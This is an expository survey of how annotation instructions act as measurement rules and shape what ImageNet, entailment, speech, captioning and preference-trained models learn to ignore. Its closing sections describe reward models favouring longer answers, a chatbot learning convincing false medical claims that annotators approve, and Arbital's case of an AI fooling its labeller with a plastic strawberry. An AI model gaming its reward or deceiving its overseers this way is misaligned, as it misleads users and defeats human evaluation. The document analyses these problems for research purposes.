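Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that agreement between annotators, the usual quality check, isn't enough. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten members of annotation teams. They treat labelling as measurement, which can be reliable (repeating it gives the same result) without being valid (the result is correct). Annotators may agree because they all follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way. If every annotator calls a mug printed on a poster a "mug" when the team wanted only real ones, they will agree perfectly on a wrong label.

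Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a statistical version of this idea. Let Y be the label that annotator i gives to example j on occasion t. In their basic model,

Y = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt.

Here μ_j is the correct label, and β_j is an error caused by the example, such as a blurred picture that misleads everyone. ρ_i is an annotator's lasting tendency, such as a habit of saying "yes" when unsure, and σ_ijt covers temporary causes such as tiredness. Chew and colleagues also have a version for subjective tasks, in which the correct label can differ between people.

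The basic equation has no separate term for the instructions. If all the annotators read the same instructions, a misleading sentence shifts their labels for an example in the same direction, as a blurred picture would. Collecting more labels under the same instructions reduces the effect of temporary mistakes but can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the picture. To isolate the instructions, a team has to give different versions to randomly chosen groups and compare their labels for the same examples. We can then add a term τ_jk for the effect of version k on example j.

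That comparison must also distinguish a general change in the labels from a change in how they treat one property. Suppose a team tries three versions of its instructions on photographs of real mugs and of mugs printed on posters, with these invented results:

| Instructions | Real mugs labelled "mug" | Printed mugs labelled "mug" |
|---|---|---|
| No rule about printed mugs | 95% | 60% |
| "If in doubt, do not label" | 85% | 50% |
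| "A printed mug counts as a mug" | 95% | 95% |

The advice about doubtful cases lowers both figures by 10 percentage points. This changes many labels but leaves a 35-point difference between real and printed mugs, so distinguishing them helps a classifier predict the labels about as much as before. The rule about printed mugs removes the difference. The team therefore needs to know both the average size of τ_jk and whether it depends on the property.

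The total shares from Kern and colleagues resemble an average of the two columns, so they can't show whether a layout affected some kinds of tweet more than others. Sap and colleagues come closer to showing this because they chose a property in advance. But their main comparison covers only tweets in African American English, so it doesn't show whether the extra information also changed labels for other tweets.

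Similar effects occur when language models do the labelling. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared versions of a prompt that were meant to be equivalent. Results from the version with rearranged clauses differed from those of the other wordings by 8 to 28 percentage points, while replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference. Running one prompt many times would not reveal this effect, just as adding annotators doesn't reveal a misleading instruction.

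### From changed labels to changed invariance

No published study appears to change the instructions about one property, train classifiers on the resulting labels and then measure whether the classifiers ignore that property. Kern and colleagues come closest, since they kept the tweets fixed and trained the same kind of model on each set of labels. But they varied the layout of the labelling task, not the instructions, and they measured accuracy and agreement rather than how the models responded to a controlled change in a tweet.

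Changes in accuracy can't fill that gap, since accuracy can fall without any change in invariance, as in the skirt example. Invariance can also change with little effect on accuracy when a property matters in only a few test examples. If 2% of the tweets quote someone else's slur in order to criticise it, a classifier that treats every quoted slur as hate speech loses at most 2 percentage points of accuracy, even though it completely ignores the difference between using a slur and quoting one.

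The tutorial by Kern and colleagues explains that a tweet discussing someone else's hate speech is not itself hate speech. To test the effect of that explanation, researchers could remove it for a random half of the annotators and train the same model separately on each group's labels. They could then test both models on pairs of tweets that contain the same slur, one using it as an insult and the other quoting it. If the explanation works as intended, the model trained on labels from annotators who saw it should distinguish the two uses more clearly.

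Such a test would need at least two groups of annotators for each version of the instructions, to show how much the models differ even when the instructions are the same. The researchers should also check that the annotators followed the explanation, perhaps by modelling the rules each annotator applied. The training tweets would have to include enough quoted slurs for the explanation to affect the labels. Relabelling a large existing collection, as researchers have done with ImageNet, would make that easier.

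A similar question is open for prompts. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), nobody had yet measured whether telling a language model to ignore a change, such as a different order of the same items, makes its answers less sensitive to that change. The paper proposes comparing the answers before and after the change instead of inferring invariance from accuracy. It also notes that researchers have tested whether written instructions can make a model rely on one of two equally useful features. The instructions sometimes worked, but strong preferences from pretraining were difficult to override.

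## ImageNet's written instructions and the classifiers trained on it

Researchers know the main rules ImageNet's annotators followed and have tested many networks trained on the dataset, so they can compare the written instructions with the classifiers' behaviour. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because there is no second version of ImageNet built from the same photographs under different rules. Something other than the instructions could therefore explain how the networks behave.

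The usual version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020), its creators took the classes from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and entered the names of each class into several search engines. Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw a grid of the resulting images with a description of one class, and selected the images that contained an object of that class. An image entered the dataset if enough workers selected it.

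In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated this process with instructions based closely on the original ones. Workers had to select a picture if it contained at least one object of the class, regardless of "occlusions, other objects, and clutter or text in the scene". They also had to leave out drawings and paintings. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) quotes the original rule as "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc."

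Workers could only accept or reject the label that the search had supplied. A rule to ignore a property therefore had more influence here than in the mug project, where a rule about position added no photographs. Without the rule about clutter, some workers might have rejected cluttered pictures, and the class would have lost them. ImageNet's instructions thus affected which pictures a class included more than how pictures were labelled.

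### Other objects in the picture

Because of the rule about other objects, ImageNet includes photographs of several things, but each photograph has only one label. Tsipras and colleagues examined 10,000 photographs from the validation set, the 50,000 images that most researchers use to test ImageNet classifiers. New annotators chose a label for every distinct object in each photograph from a short list of plausible labels, and said which object was the main one. They found objects from at least two ImageNet classes in 2,156 of the photographs. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label.

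Suppose a photograph shows a mug beside a teapot. Its label depends on whether it came from the search for "mug" or the search for "teapot". If nothing in the picture indicates which search it came from, a network can only guess which object to name.

The networks did much better than guessing, even on the 650 photographs where people disagreed with the label. Tsipras and colleagues give the example of the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. Photographs in that class often show a military uniform, which people tend to find more prominent than the helmet, while photographs in the class "military uniform" seldom show a pickelhaube. A network that has learned this can answer "pickelhaube" when it detects both the helmet and a uniform.

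Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, measured the effect for individual classes. They relabelled the validation set, allowing several labels per photograph, and calculated how often a model would match the original label if it chose at random among the valid ones. For "desktop computer" it would match 29.9% of the time, because most of those photographs also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. In this class, VGG16 matched the original label 60.0% of the time and Noisy Student, one of the best models of 2020, 71.1%.

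"Are we done with ImageNet?" concludes that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting biases in how it was labelled. A comparison of models' accuracy on the original and new labels supports this. Each extra percentage point on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

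Part of this could be harmless. Photographs returned for "desktop computer" may show the whole machine, while those returned for "monitor" may show a close-up of the screen, so a model might be responding to the main object in each picture. But that can't explain the 650 photographs in which most people thought the main object was something other than the labelled object.

It's also unclear how far these networks ignored clutter. Accuracy against the original labels was about 10 percentage points lower on photographs with several objects, but the difference almost disappeared when a network got credit for naming any object in the picture. The extra objects therefore seldom prevented a network from recognising something, but they affected which object it named. A proper test of invariance would compare photographs of the same mug with and without a teapot beside it.

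Workers labelling ImageNet were instructed to disregard other objects in a photograph, yet those objects became useful clues to the label. This was only partly due to the instructions, which allowed photographs containing other objects, such as a teapot, into the dataset. The objects became informative because of the decision to keep one label per photograph, chosen by a search engine. If workers had rejected every crowded scene, they would have removed the clue, but also the variety of backgrounds that might teach a network to cope with clutter.

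The instructions also left out how finely workers should distinguish similar classes. Workers judged each class without knowing what the others were. Beyer and colleagues show a school bus labelled "passenger car" and a feather boa labelled "quill". Both labels are understandable answers to a yes-or-no question about one class. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker who isn't a dog expert will probably accept the wrong one. In such cases the search engine effectively determined the label. A few classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are duplicates, so no feature of the object could distinguish them.

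Networks didn't reproduce all of these mistakes. Beyer and colleagues looked at photographs where a model's prediction differed from the original label and the new labels matched only one of the two. For the best models, the new labels matched the prediction more often. Errors that follow no pattern are hard to learn, but networks can learn the link between helmets and uniforms because it occurs throughout a class.

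### Photographs only

The rule against drawings removed a kind of variation that Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues later collected in ImageNet-R, a test set presented in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). The test set contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, tattoos and toys. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs from these classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

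Filtering fine detail out of CIFAR-10 made a network insensitive to fine detail, but excluding drawings from ImageNet didn't make its classifiers insensitive to style. The likely reason is that the filtered CIFAR-10 images contained only coarse patterns, which are still present in unfiltered images, whereas ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on the natural textures in photographs, which line drawings lack.

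More data from the same source hardly helped. Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a network on the full ImageNet, which has about 14 million labelled images, and its error rate on renditions was still 62.8%. Pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures could help, but they point out that Instagram contains renditions. The Instagram pretraining also used more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including renditions.

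The results in *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) show how much the training data may matter. The first three models in the table were trained on ImageNet, while CLIP, released in 2021, was trained on a much larger collection of web images and their captions.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (1,000 classes) | ImageNet-R accuracy (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 21.1% |
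| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 35.4% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | 75.8% | 41.3% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 75.0% | 87.7% |

CLIP was no better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet but more than twice as accurate on renditions, so at least one model had overcome much of the problem by 2021. The other models' low scores therefore apply to networks trained on ImageNet rather than to image classifiers in general.

CLIP also differs from ResNet-50 in its size, loss function and use of captions, any of which might have helped. *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) cites a 2022 study in which Fang and colleagues attributed the robustness of such models mainly to the diversity of their training images and found little benefit from language itself. This makes coverage the best candidate for explaining CLIP's robustness.

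But the rule against drawings may not be the reason ImageNet has so few of them. ImageNet's creators searched for the names of objects, which may have returned mostly photographs, so workers might have seen few drawings even if they had been free to accept them. To find renditions, Hendrycks and colleagues added words such as "cartoon" and "origami" to their searches.

Researchers could investigate this by testing whether a network recognises new drawings better in classes where the rule failed than in classes with almost no renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that a handful of ImageNet classes, such as "triceratops", contain many renditions. The network's architecture, loss function and total amount of training data would be the same for both groups. However, a triceratops has an unusually distinctive outline, so the comparison would need many classes and some control for how easy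 each is to draw.

Hendrycks and colleagues provided more direct evidence by using a program to repaint the training photographs in the styles of artworks while keeping the original labels. This lowered ResNet-50's error rate on renditions from 63.9% to 58.5% but raised its error rate on ordinary photographs from 7.9% to 8.9%. The best combination of augmentations reduced the error rate on renditions to 53.2%. Artificial variation in style therefore helped, but the networks still misclassified more than half of the renditions.

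### Statues, toys and other depictions

A rule against drawings doesn't settle whether a photograph of a model or statue counts as an image of the object it depicts. In one draft of their new test set, Recht and colleagues noticed that about half the images for "great white shark" showed museum models or outdoor statues. The workers who accepted these images hadn't broken any written rule. The original validation set had fewer artificial sharks, so the researchers replaced some of those in the new set.

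The same gap in the instructions makes the results on ImageNet-R harder to interpret. The photographs-only rule excludes a cartoon of a lighthouse but allows a photograph of a sculpture or a plush toy. ResNet-50's error rate of 63.9% covers both kinds of picture, so the rule can't account for all of it. If the rule is the main cause, networks should do better on photographs of toys than on cartoons. They might still do badly on both, since a plush lion lacks the texture of a real one and workers may have rejected many toys without being told to.

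*ImageNet-D* (2024), a test set of computer-generated images, asked workers about appearance and function separately. They judged whether they could recognise the object, allowing for rare backgrounds, textures, materials and styles, and then whether it could be used as the real thing. Before starting, they practised on two images with the correct answers supplied.

A knitted mug passes the first question if its shape is recognisable, but fails the second because it can't hold coffee. To satisfy both, a classifier would have to learn to ignore whether a mug is glass or steel but detect when it is wool. The workers were only checking a test set, so we can't tell from their answers whether a network would learn that distinction. But the answers show that "ignore the material" is too vague a rule for a team that cares what the object is for.

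### Position, which the instructions leave out

The instructions that Recht and colleagues used have no rule about where an object should be in the picture. The range of object positions depended on the photographers, the searches that found their photographs and, during training, random cropping. Photographers often put their subject near the middle. The usual way to prepare an ImageNet test image takes advantage of this by shrinking the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and keeping the central 224-by-224-pixel square.

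Taesiri and colleagues tested how much the choice of region mattered. They divided each picture into a three-by-three grid and zoomed in or out around the centre of each cell. They counted a picture as correctly classified at a cell if any zoom setting there produced the right answer. Accuracy was highest at the central cell in every dataset. On ImageNet, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches, accuracy at the worst cell was about one to five percentage points lower. The gap was about 25 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, and about 23 points on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs taken with controlled viewpoints and backgrounds.

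ImageNet's objects could still be concentrated near the centre of the frame despite the small gap. Some settings zoom out so far that a crop around the top left cell also includes the middle of the picture. The results also depend on how well a network recognises objects in each position, as well as on where the objects are. The test is better evidence of a strong centre bias in the two difficult collections than of a weak one in ImageNet.

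The zoom experiments show that the networks' answers depend on framing. ResNet-50 classified 75.8% of the validation images correctly with the standard crop. When Taesiri and colleagues counted an image as correct if any of 36 selected framings produced the right label, the figure was 94.5%. Choosing 36 classes at random would include the right one only 3.6% of the time.

That comparison exaggerates how much better framing could help, because identifying the successful crop requires knowing the label. Random guessing is also too easy a baseline, since a network that confuses two breeds of terrier has a good chance of naming the right one at least once in 36 attempts. Even so, many answers changed with the framing, though the instructions give no reason to label a visible object differently when it is framed differently.

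The missing rule probably had little to do with this, since most workers would have accepted an off-centre mug anyway. To change which object positions the dataset covered, ImageNet's creators would have needed to collect photographs differently, as PASCAL VOC's creators did.

### How many workers must agree

Two teams can use the same instructions and still produce different datasets if they require different levels of agreement among workers. Recht and colleagues discovered how large this effect could be while testing whether years of work on ImageNet had overfitted classifiers to its test images. They gathered new candidate images from Flickr, mostly from the year after ImageNet's final collection, and showed each to at least ten workers. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who selected it for its class.

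The grids also contained images from the original validation set, which the same workers selected 71% of the time on average. Recht and colleagues then built three test sets of 10,000 images each from the new candidates and compared existing classifiers' accuracy on these sets with their accuracy on the original set.

| How the researchers chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
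|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of original images in each class | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked every set by hand and removed incorrect images, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the differences. The same models' accuracy varied by about 14 percentage points depending on how strictly the researchers filtered the candidate images. That is more than the spread among nearly all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested.

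The images in the first row were much harder for classifiers than the originals, even though their selection frequency was almost the same. Classifiers kept nearly the same ranking on them, which is evidence against the newest models having simply adapted to the old test images. Recht and colleagues suspected that small differences in the annotation process made the new images harder. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later reanalysis that found statistical bias in how the set was built and estimated an accuracy drop of only 3.6% after correcting for it.

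Such a bias can arise because ten votes give only a rough estimate of how often workers would select an image. Suppose each worker has a 90% chance of selecting a clear image and a 50% chance of selecting a doubtful one. An image with seven votes out of ten could be either. If 80% of the original images are clear but only 50% of the new candidates are, about a third of the original images with seven votes are doubtful, compared with about two thirds of the new ones. Matching the votes would then produce a harder test set, even though its selection frequencies match those of the original.

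This problem affects the comparison with the original images much more than the comparison between the three new sets. The new sets still show that classifiers are more accurate on images selected with a stricter threshold.

However, the experiment changed the test images but not the training images. A strict threshold for training images would probably remove unusual poses and small objects, leaving a network with less evidence that pose and size don't matter. Recht and colleagues list such properties as possible reasons some images were harder, but don't establish which were responsible.

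In their final check, they also removed images that were blurry, severely occluded or unrepresentative of the class, and images in which the object was small. This partly reversed the workers' instructions, which were to select objects regardless of occlusion. Anyone who read only those instructions would overestimate how much occlusion the finished dataset contains. Over successive rounds, the check raised a ResNet's accuracy on the matched set by about 4 percentage points.

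### Changing the filter and keeping the source

Feuer and colleagues' study of automatic filtering comes closer to isolating how an acceptance rule affects training. They used YFCC, a large collection of captioned pictures from Flickr. A program kept only the pictures whose captions matched exactly one class in a list of names. They then trained models similar to CLIP on these pictures and their captions. Because the captions served as labels, the list of names affected only which pictures the models saw.

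The table compares a random sample with two lists of names. The last column is the average accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, a set of sketches and a new test set from Recht and colleagues.

| Training pictures | Number | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on the four other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2.0 million | 11.9% | 5.4% |
| Matched to ImageNet's default class names | 2.3 million | 14.8% | 8.7% |
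| Matched to the researchers' own list of names | 2.2 million | 16.7% | 10.8% |

With the random sample, accuracy on the other sets was 45% of accuracy on ImageNet. This rose to 59% with the default names and 65% with the researchers' list. Changing the filter therefore raised accuracy on unusual images by a larger proportion than accuracy on ImageNet. The source, type of model and approximate number of pictures stayed the same.

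Neither list mentions drawing style, so the gain doesn't show what would happen if a team allowed drawings. The average also combines several kinds of difficulty. All these models were very inaccurate, and Feuer and colleagues warn that patterns among weak models may not hold for strong ones.

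## Labelling rules that drop information in text, speech, captions and preference data

ImageNet's labels are class names, so its rules about clutter and drawings mostly affected which photographs entered the dataset. When the label is a transcript or a caption, the instructions also determine what the label contains. If transcribers leave out every "um", or caption writers never mention which object is on the left, a model learns from labels that lack this information.

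### Verb tense in textual entailment

The Recognising Textual Entailment challenge was a competition for programs that draw conclusions from text. For each pair of a text and a hypothesis, annotators judged whether someone who read the text would infer that the hypothesis was most likely true. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) lists the guidelines for the first challenge, including the rule that "tense aspects are ignored", because the text and hypothesis might come from documents written at different times. A Monday article saying that a company "will buy" its rival and a Friday article saying that it "has bought" the rival can describe the same purchase.

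The labels fit this rule. In one example, "Google files for its long awaited IPO" counts as entailing "Google goes public", although a company files before it goes public. This label suits a search engine that gathers articles about one event, but it would mislead a program that has to report whether the event has happened yet.

The reason for the rule is weaker when annotators know which document a sentence came from. A pilot task in the 2009 challenge required systems to find every corpus sentence that entailed a given hypothesis. In *Considering Discourse References in Textual Entailment Annotation*, Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues (2009) list references to time among the problems that arose during annotation.

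Kober, Bijl de Vroe and Steedman (2019), in *Temporal and Aspectual Entailment*, built a test that depends on tense and aspect, the grammatical marking of whether an event is finished or still going on. "John is visiting London" entails that John has arrived in London, but "John will visit London" does not. The test has 11,138 pairs of short sentences, and 78% are not entailments.

Two networks trained on large entailment collections were right on 51% and 58% of the pairs. Always answering "no entailment" would have scored 78%, and choosing the most common answer for each combination of tenses, without considering the verbs' meanings, would have scored 80%. Several pretrained models, including BERT, also did worse than the tense-based rule when the researchers used the similarity between two phrases to predict entailment. Yet a probe on BERT's representations distinguished correct verb forms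 such as "will visit" from incorrect ones such as "will visiting" with an average accuracy of 91%. BERT's representations therefore contained information about verb forms that the similarity-based predictions didn't use.

These failures match the rule about tense, but the rule probably didn't cause them, because neither network had trained on the challenge's data. Kober and colleagues point out that few examples in existing entailment collections depend on tense. They also blame the models' reliance on similarity between words. In word2vec, an older method of representing words as lists of numbers, "is visiting" is about as similar to "has left" (0.58) as to "will leave" (0.57), although someone who is visiting a city has not left it. People find such judgements difficult too, and the two researchers who labelled the test initially disagreed on almost 20% of the pairs.

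*Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (2020) shows how labels change under a rule that takes tense into account. It takes sentence pairs from MNLI, another large entailment collection, and puts one sentence in the past tense and the other in the future. It then changes "entailment" or "contradiction" to "neutral", because the sentences now describe different times. Annotators who ignored tense would have kept the original labels. Three experts checked a sample and agreed with 76% of the changed labels, so even specialists didn't always treat tense as decisive.

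Newer language models have a related problem. If someone was running, they ran, but someone who was building a house may never have built one. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) reports that open-weight models tended to infer that activities like building a house had been completed, even when the text explicitly ruled this out. Changing the prompt helped somewhat, but also made the models reject valid inferences such as the one about running. The models' internal representations often distinguished "was building" from "built", but strong expectations about goals dominated their answers. Those expectations could easily come from ordinary writing, which probably mentions finished houses more often than abandoned ones, and are much less likely to come from an annotation rule in the first entailment challenge.

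### "Um" and false starts in speech

A word-for-word transcript might read "I, I, uh, li- like it", whereas a cleaned transcript of the same recording would read "I like it". The cleaned version leaves out disfluencies, which are fillers, repetitions and false starts. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) tested how this choice affects Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They trained a medium-sized version on mixtures containing from 0% to 100% word-for-word transcripts.

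The F1 score here combines the share of real disfluencies that a model transcribed with the share of its transcribed disfluencies that were real. When 10% of the training transcripts were word for word, the F1 score was 2%. When about 15% to 85% were word for word, the model sometimes transcribed disfluencies and sometimes left them out. German speech showed the same pattern, although the word-for-word training transcripts were all in English. Whisper had already learned both languages, which may explain why the effect spread much further than the invariances that Zhou and colleagues tried to transfer between classes of characters.

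This study comes close to the missing experiment, which would change a labelling rule and measure what a model ignores. The main difference is that GPT-4o, a language model, produced the cleaned versions from word-for-word transcripts, instead of people following two sets of instructions. The rule was therefore applied more uniformly than it would be in practice. Whisper's original 680,000 hours of training audio came from the web, with transcripts in many styles, and some transcribers may have cleaned up speech out of habit, without any written rule.

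*Automatic Disfluency Detection from Untranscribed Speech* (2023) reports that standard Whisper transcribes fluent words well but generally omits disfluent ones. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) presents a version trained further on word-for-word transcripts. Its developers, Wagner and colleagues, compared it with Whisper-medium on English recordings.

| Recogniser | Word error rate, word-for-word reference | Word error rate, cleaned reference | F1 for disfluencies |
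|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 10.9% | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| CrisperWhisper | 6.4% | 20.5% | 73.2% |

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. The recogniser trained on word-for-word transcripts made fewer errors by one standard and more by the other, although the two recognisers may differ in other ways too. Whisper's output did not follow the cleaning rule closely. Most of its errors against the cleaned references were added words, perhaps because those references leave out more than its training transcripts did.

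The choice of rule should matter little on speech with few disfluencies. *CrisperWhisper* reports word error rates within 0.01 of Whisper large-v2's on LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading aloud, and on Common Voice.

A recogniser might also omit fillers because they are short and hard to hear. Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, tested this explanation with Qwen3-ASR, a newer recogniser, on meeting recordings containing 3,067 "uh"s and "um"s. It transcribed only 6.6% of them. Kim then used simple classifiers to read the recogniser's internal activations and insert the missing fillers, without changing the recogniser or any word in its output. This raised the share transcribed to 74.0%, and 93.3% of the fillers in the final transcripts were correct.

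The recogniser had therefore processed most of the fillers it left out. Kim cautions that some of the classifiers' success may come from fitting them on labelled recordings, so their success doesn't measure only what the recogniser encodes. But information about the fillers must have been available in the activations, whether or not the recogniser could use it. Wagner and colleagues found further evidence for this in Whisper. They froze all its original weights and trained only a few new input tokens, including some that specify which style to follow. This raised its F1 score for English disfluencies from 12% to 53%.

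Besides cleaned transcripts, earlier training on written text could also contribute to the omissions. Written text contains few fillers, so a recogniser whose output stage began as a language model could be biased towards fluent sentences before it is trained on any transcripts. This can't fully explain the results with mixed transcripts, because every model in that experiment started from the same version of Whisper.

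Differences in transcription style can also be mistaken for differences in recognition accuracy. Wagner and colleagues compared Whisper's output with two reference transcripts of the same TED talks. Its word error rate was 5.7% against one and 7.3% against the other, although it missed 3.8% of the content words in both cases. In meeting recordings, they attribute about 60% of Whisper's reported errors to differences in style. A team that compares two recognisers on such a test may be measuring which one was trained on transcripts closer in style to the references.

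### Left, right and number in captions

"A mug and a plate on a table" is a correct caption whether the mug is to the left or right of the plate. If most captions don't mention left or right, they drop information about position much as a class label does. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, call this reporting bias. People usually mention what a listener would want to know, which rarely includes which side of the plate the mug is on.

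An estimated 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, describe a spatial relation that is visible in the picture. This estimate comes from searching the captions for phrases such as "left of" and "under" and checking a sample by hand. By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions. In COCO, where paid annotators wrote the captions, the estimate for spatial relations is 3.7%. COCO's instructions didn't ask for positions or counts, and they told annotators not to describe what might have happened before or after the scene.

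To isolate the effect of instructions, Kamath and colleagues collected new captions for the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. The instructions for LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, two collections used to train vision-language models, call for counts and positions. The researchers' own instructions also call for negation (what is absent) and what happens before or after the scene.

| Captions that mention | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | Researchers' own |
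|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| Spatial relations | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |
| Before or after | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |
| Negation | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |

With only 100 captions for each set of instructions, small differences may be due to chance, but the increases in negation and time are too large for that. Annotators mostly added what the instructions asked for. Asking only for longer captions had a narrower effect. Under COCO's instructions with a 50-word minimum, 10 of 50 captions included a spatial relation and 25 included a count, but none included negation or time.

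Models trained on captions do poorly on the properties that captions omit. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023) tested 18 models on basic spatial relations and found that they did far worse than people. Kamath and colleagues used part of the same test, in which a model must choose whether one household object is on, under, left of or right of another. Guessing would score 25%. Five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, scored between 26.0% and 30.6%, and one of the two smallest scored highest.

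The researchers evaluated 32 versions of OpenCLIP, trained on between 80 million and two billion pictures. Larger models and more data made no clear difference to spatial relations either. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation. This fits the idea that captions are the problem, since collecting more of them from the same source barely changes the proportion that mention position.

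CLIP's training objective could also explain the result. CLIP learns by matching the pictures in a batch with their captions. If only one picture in the batch contains a mug and a plate, the words "mug" and "plate" are enough to find its caption, even if the caption also says "left of". CLIP would need to use "left of" only if the batch contained another picture with the mug to the right of the plate. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this objective allows CLIP to ignore such words even when captions include them.

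Their results on negation suggest that it does ignore some of them. When OpenCLIP had to choose the one true statement among four of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red", it scored between 11.5% and 13.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Its errors were consistent with skipping the word "not" and looking for the attribute. The scaling results can't separate this explanation from reporting bias, because the larger training runs changed neither the objective nor the kind of caption.

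Changing the training data gives a more direct test. Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples, either 6.9% or 39% of which involved counting. As expected, accuracy on a counting test was higher with the larger share (54.4%) than with the smaller (50.7%), but the difference is only about 19 of the 507 test pictures. The extra examples also came from an existing set of counting questions, so the experiment didn't train a model on captions written under the new instructions.

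Some vision-language models can tell left from right reliably. On the spatial test, Molmo 7B-D, whose training data include PixMo, scored 87.6%, Qwen2-VL scored 98.3% and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5%. All three date from 2024 or earlier. Their developers may have deliberately collected data about positions, but the training data for the two highest-scoring models are not public, so we can't tell from their scores which change solved the problem.

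### Length and truth in preference data

Developers of chatbots often ask annotators which of two answers is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. In a common formulation, the probability that annotators prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. A difference of zero means that annotators are equally likely to choose either answer, and a difference of 1 means that they choose the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time.

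Annotators may respond to a property that the guidelines treat as irrelevant, such as length. Suppose the guidelines say to judge only whether an answer is correct and clear, but 200 extra words affect annotators' choices as much as one point of quality. If two answers are equally good but one is 200 words longer, annotators choose the longer one 73% of the time. A reward model that predicts these choices accurately will score the longer answer one point higher. A model that ignored length, as the guidelines told annotators to do, would fit the labels less well.

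Annotators without information about dialect also labelled harmless tweets in African American English as offensive. With preference data, it may be harder to tell whether the annotators are at fault, because a longer answer may contain a useful example or caveat. A preference for longer answers therefore doesn't by itself show that annotators broke the rule. Checking this requires comparing answers that differ in length but not in useful content.

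Annotators may also be unable to detect a property that the guidelines require them to judge, such as whether a technical claim is true. Suppose two answers about a medicine are equally long and well written, but one gives the wrong dose. If no annotator can tell which dose is right, they will choose each answer about half the time. The labels then contain no information about whether the claim is true, so a reward model can ignore its truth without losing accuracy on those labels. This is excessive invariance, because the guidelines require annotators to choose the answer with the correct dose.

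The two failures can combine. Suppose 10% of annotators check the dose and always choose the correct answer, while the others respond only to length. If the answers are equally long, annotators choose the correct one 55% of the time. If the wrong answer is 200 words longer, this falls to about 34%, so an accurate model of the annotators' choices would give the wrong answer a higher score. Collecting more choices from the same mix of annotators would only make the 34% estimate more precise.

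Language models that act as annotators can have the same difficulty with facts. GPT-4 generated much of the training text for LLaVA-1.5 under instructions that asked for counts and relative positions. Kamath and colleagues found number words in 12.4% of the training examples, but estimate that only 6.0% described a count visible in the picture. Some of the other examples with number words used them for something else, but many gave wrong counts because GPT-4 followed the instruction to mention numbers but couldn't count reliably. The examples are descriptions rather than choices between answers, so these figures don't show how often annotators prefer answers with false claims.

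### Learning the labelling process

A model that learns to favour long answers has learned something true about the annotators, but not what the developers wanted. Arbital's AI alignment article *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* extends this idea with an example in which one person puts objects in front of an AI system's camera and another presses a button whenever there seems to be a strawberry on a pedestal. The developers want the system to learn the concept "strawberry", but the training data record when someone pressed the button, which also depends on what that person saw, believed and did.

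Suppose the person who presses a button to label strawberries slips and presses it by accident when the object is a scarf. A model of everything that leads to a button press could explain that label, but no fact about strawberries does. A concept based on the labelling process can therefore fit the data at least as well as the intended concept, and better wherever annotators make predictable mistakes. A system that used this concept might produce a plastic strawberry that fools the annotator.

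Testing the system on new examples may not reveal the problem. If the annotator is asked to label the plastic strawberry, they will press the button and so confirm that it counts. Similarly, if a chatbot learns to write convincing false claims about medicines, annotators who can't check the claims will approve them again.

The argument is strongest for a system that can model its annotators in detail, and Arbital presents it mainly as a problem for very advanced AI. The strawberry's shape may be much easier for a weaker learner to learn than a person's psychology, and a single accident gives it little to learn from. Arbital also says it may be possible to restrict a learning algorithm to simpler concepts, although a capable system might find a complicated description of the strawberry that contains a disguised model of the annotator.

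Simpler versions of the problem don't require a model to understand people. The ImageNet networks learned to name the pickelhaube instead of the uniform from a visual pattern that the labelling process had left in the data, without any concept of a search engine.

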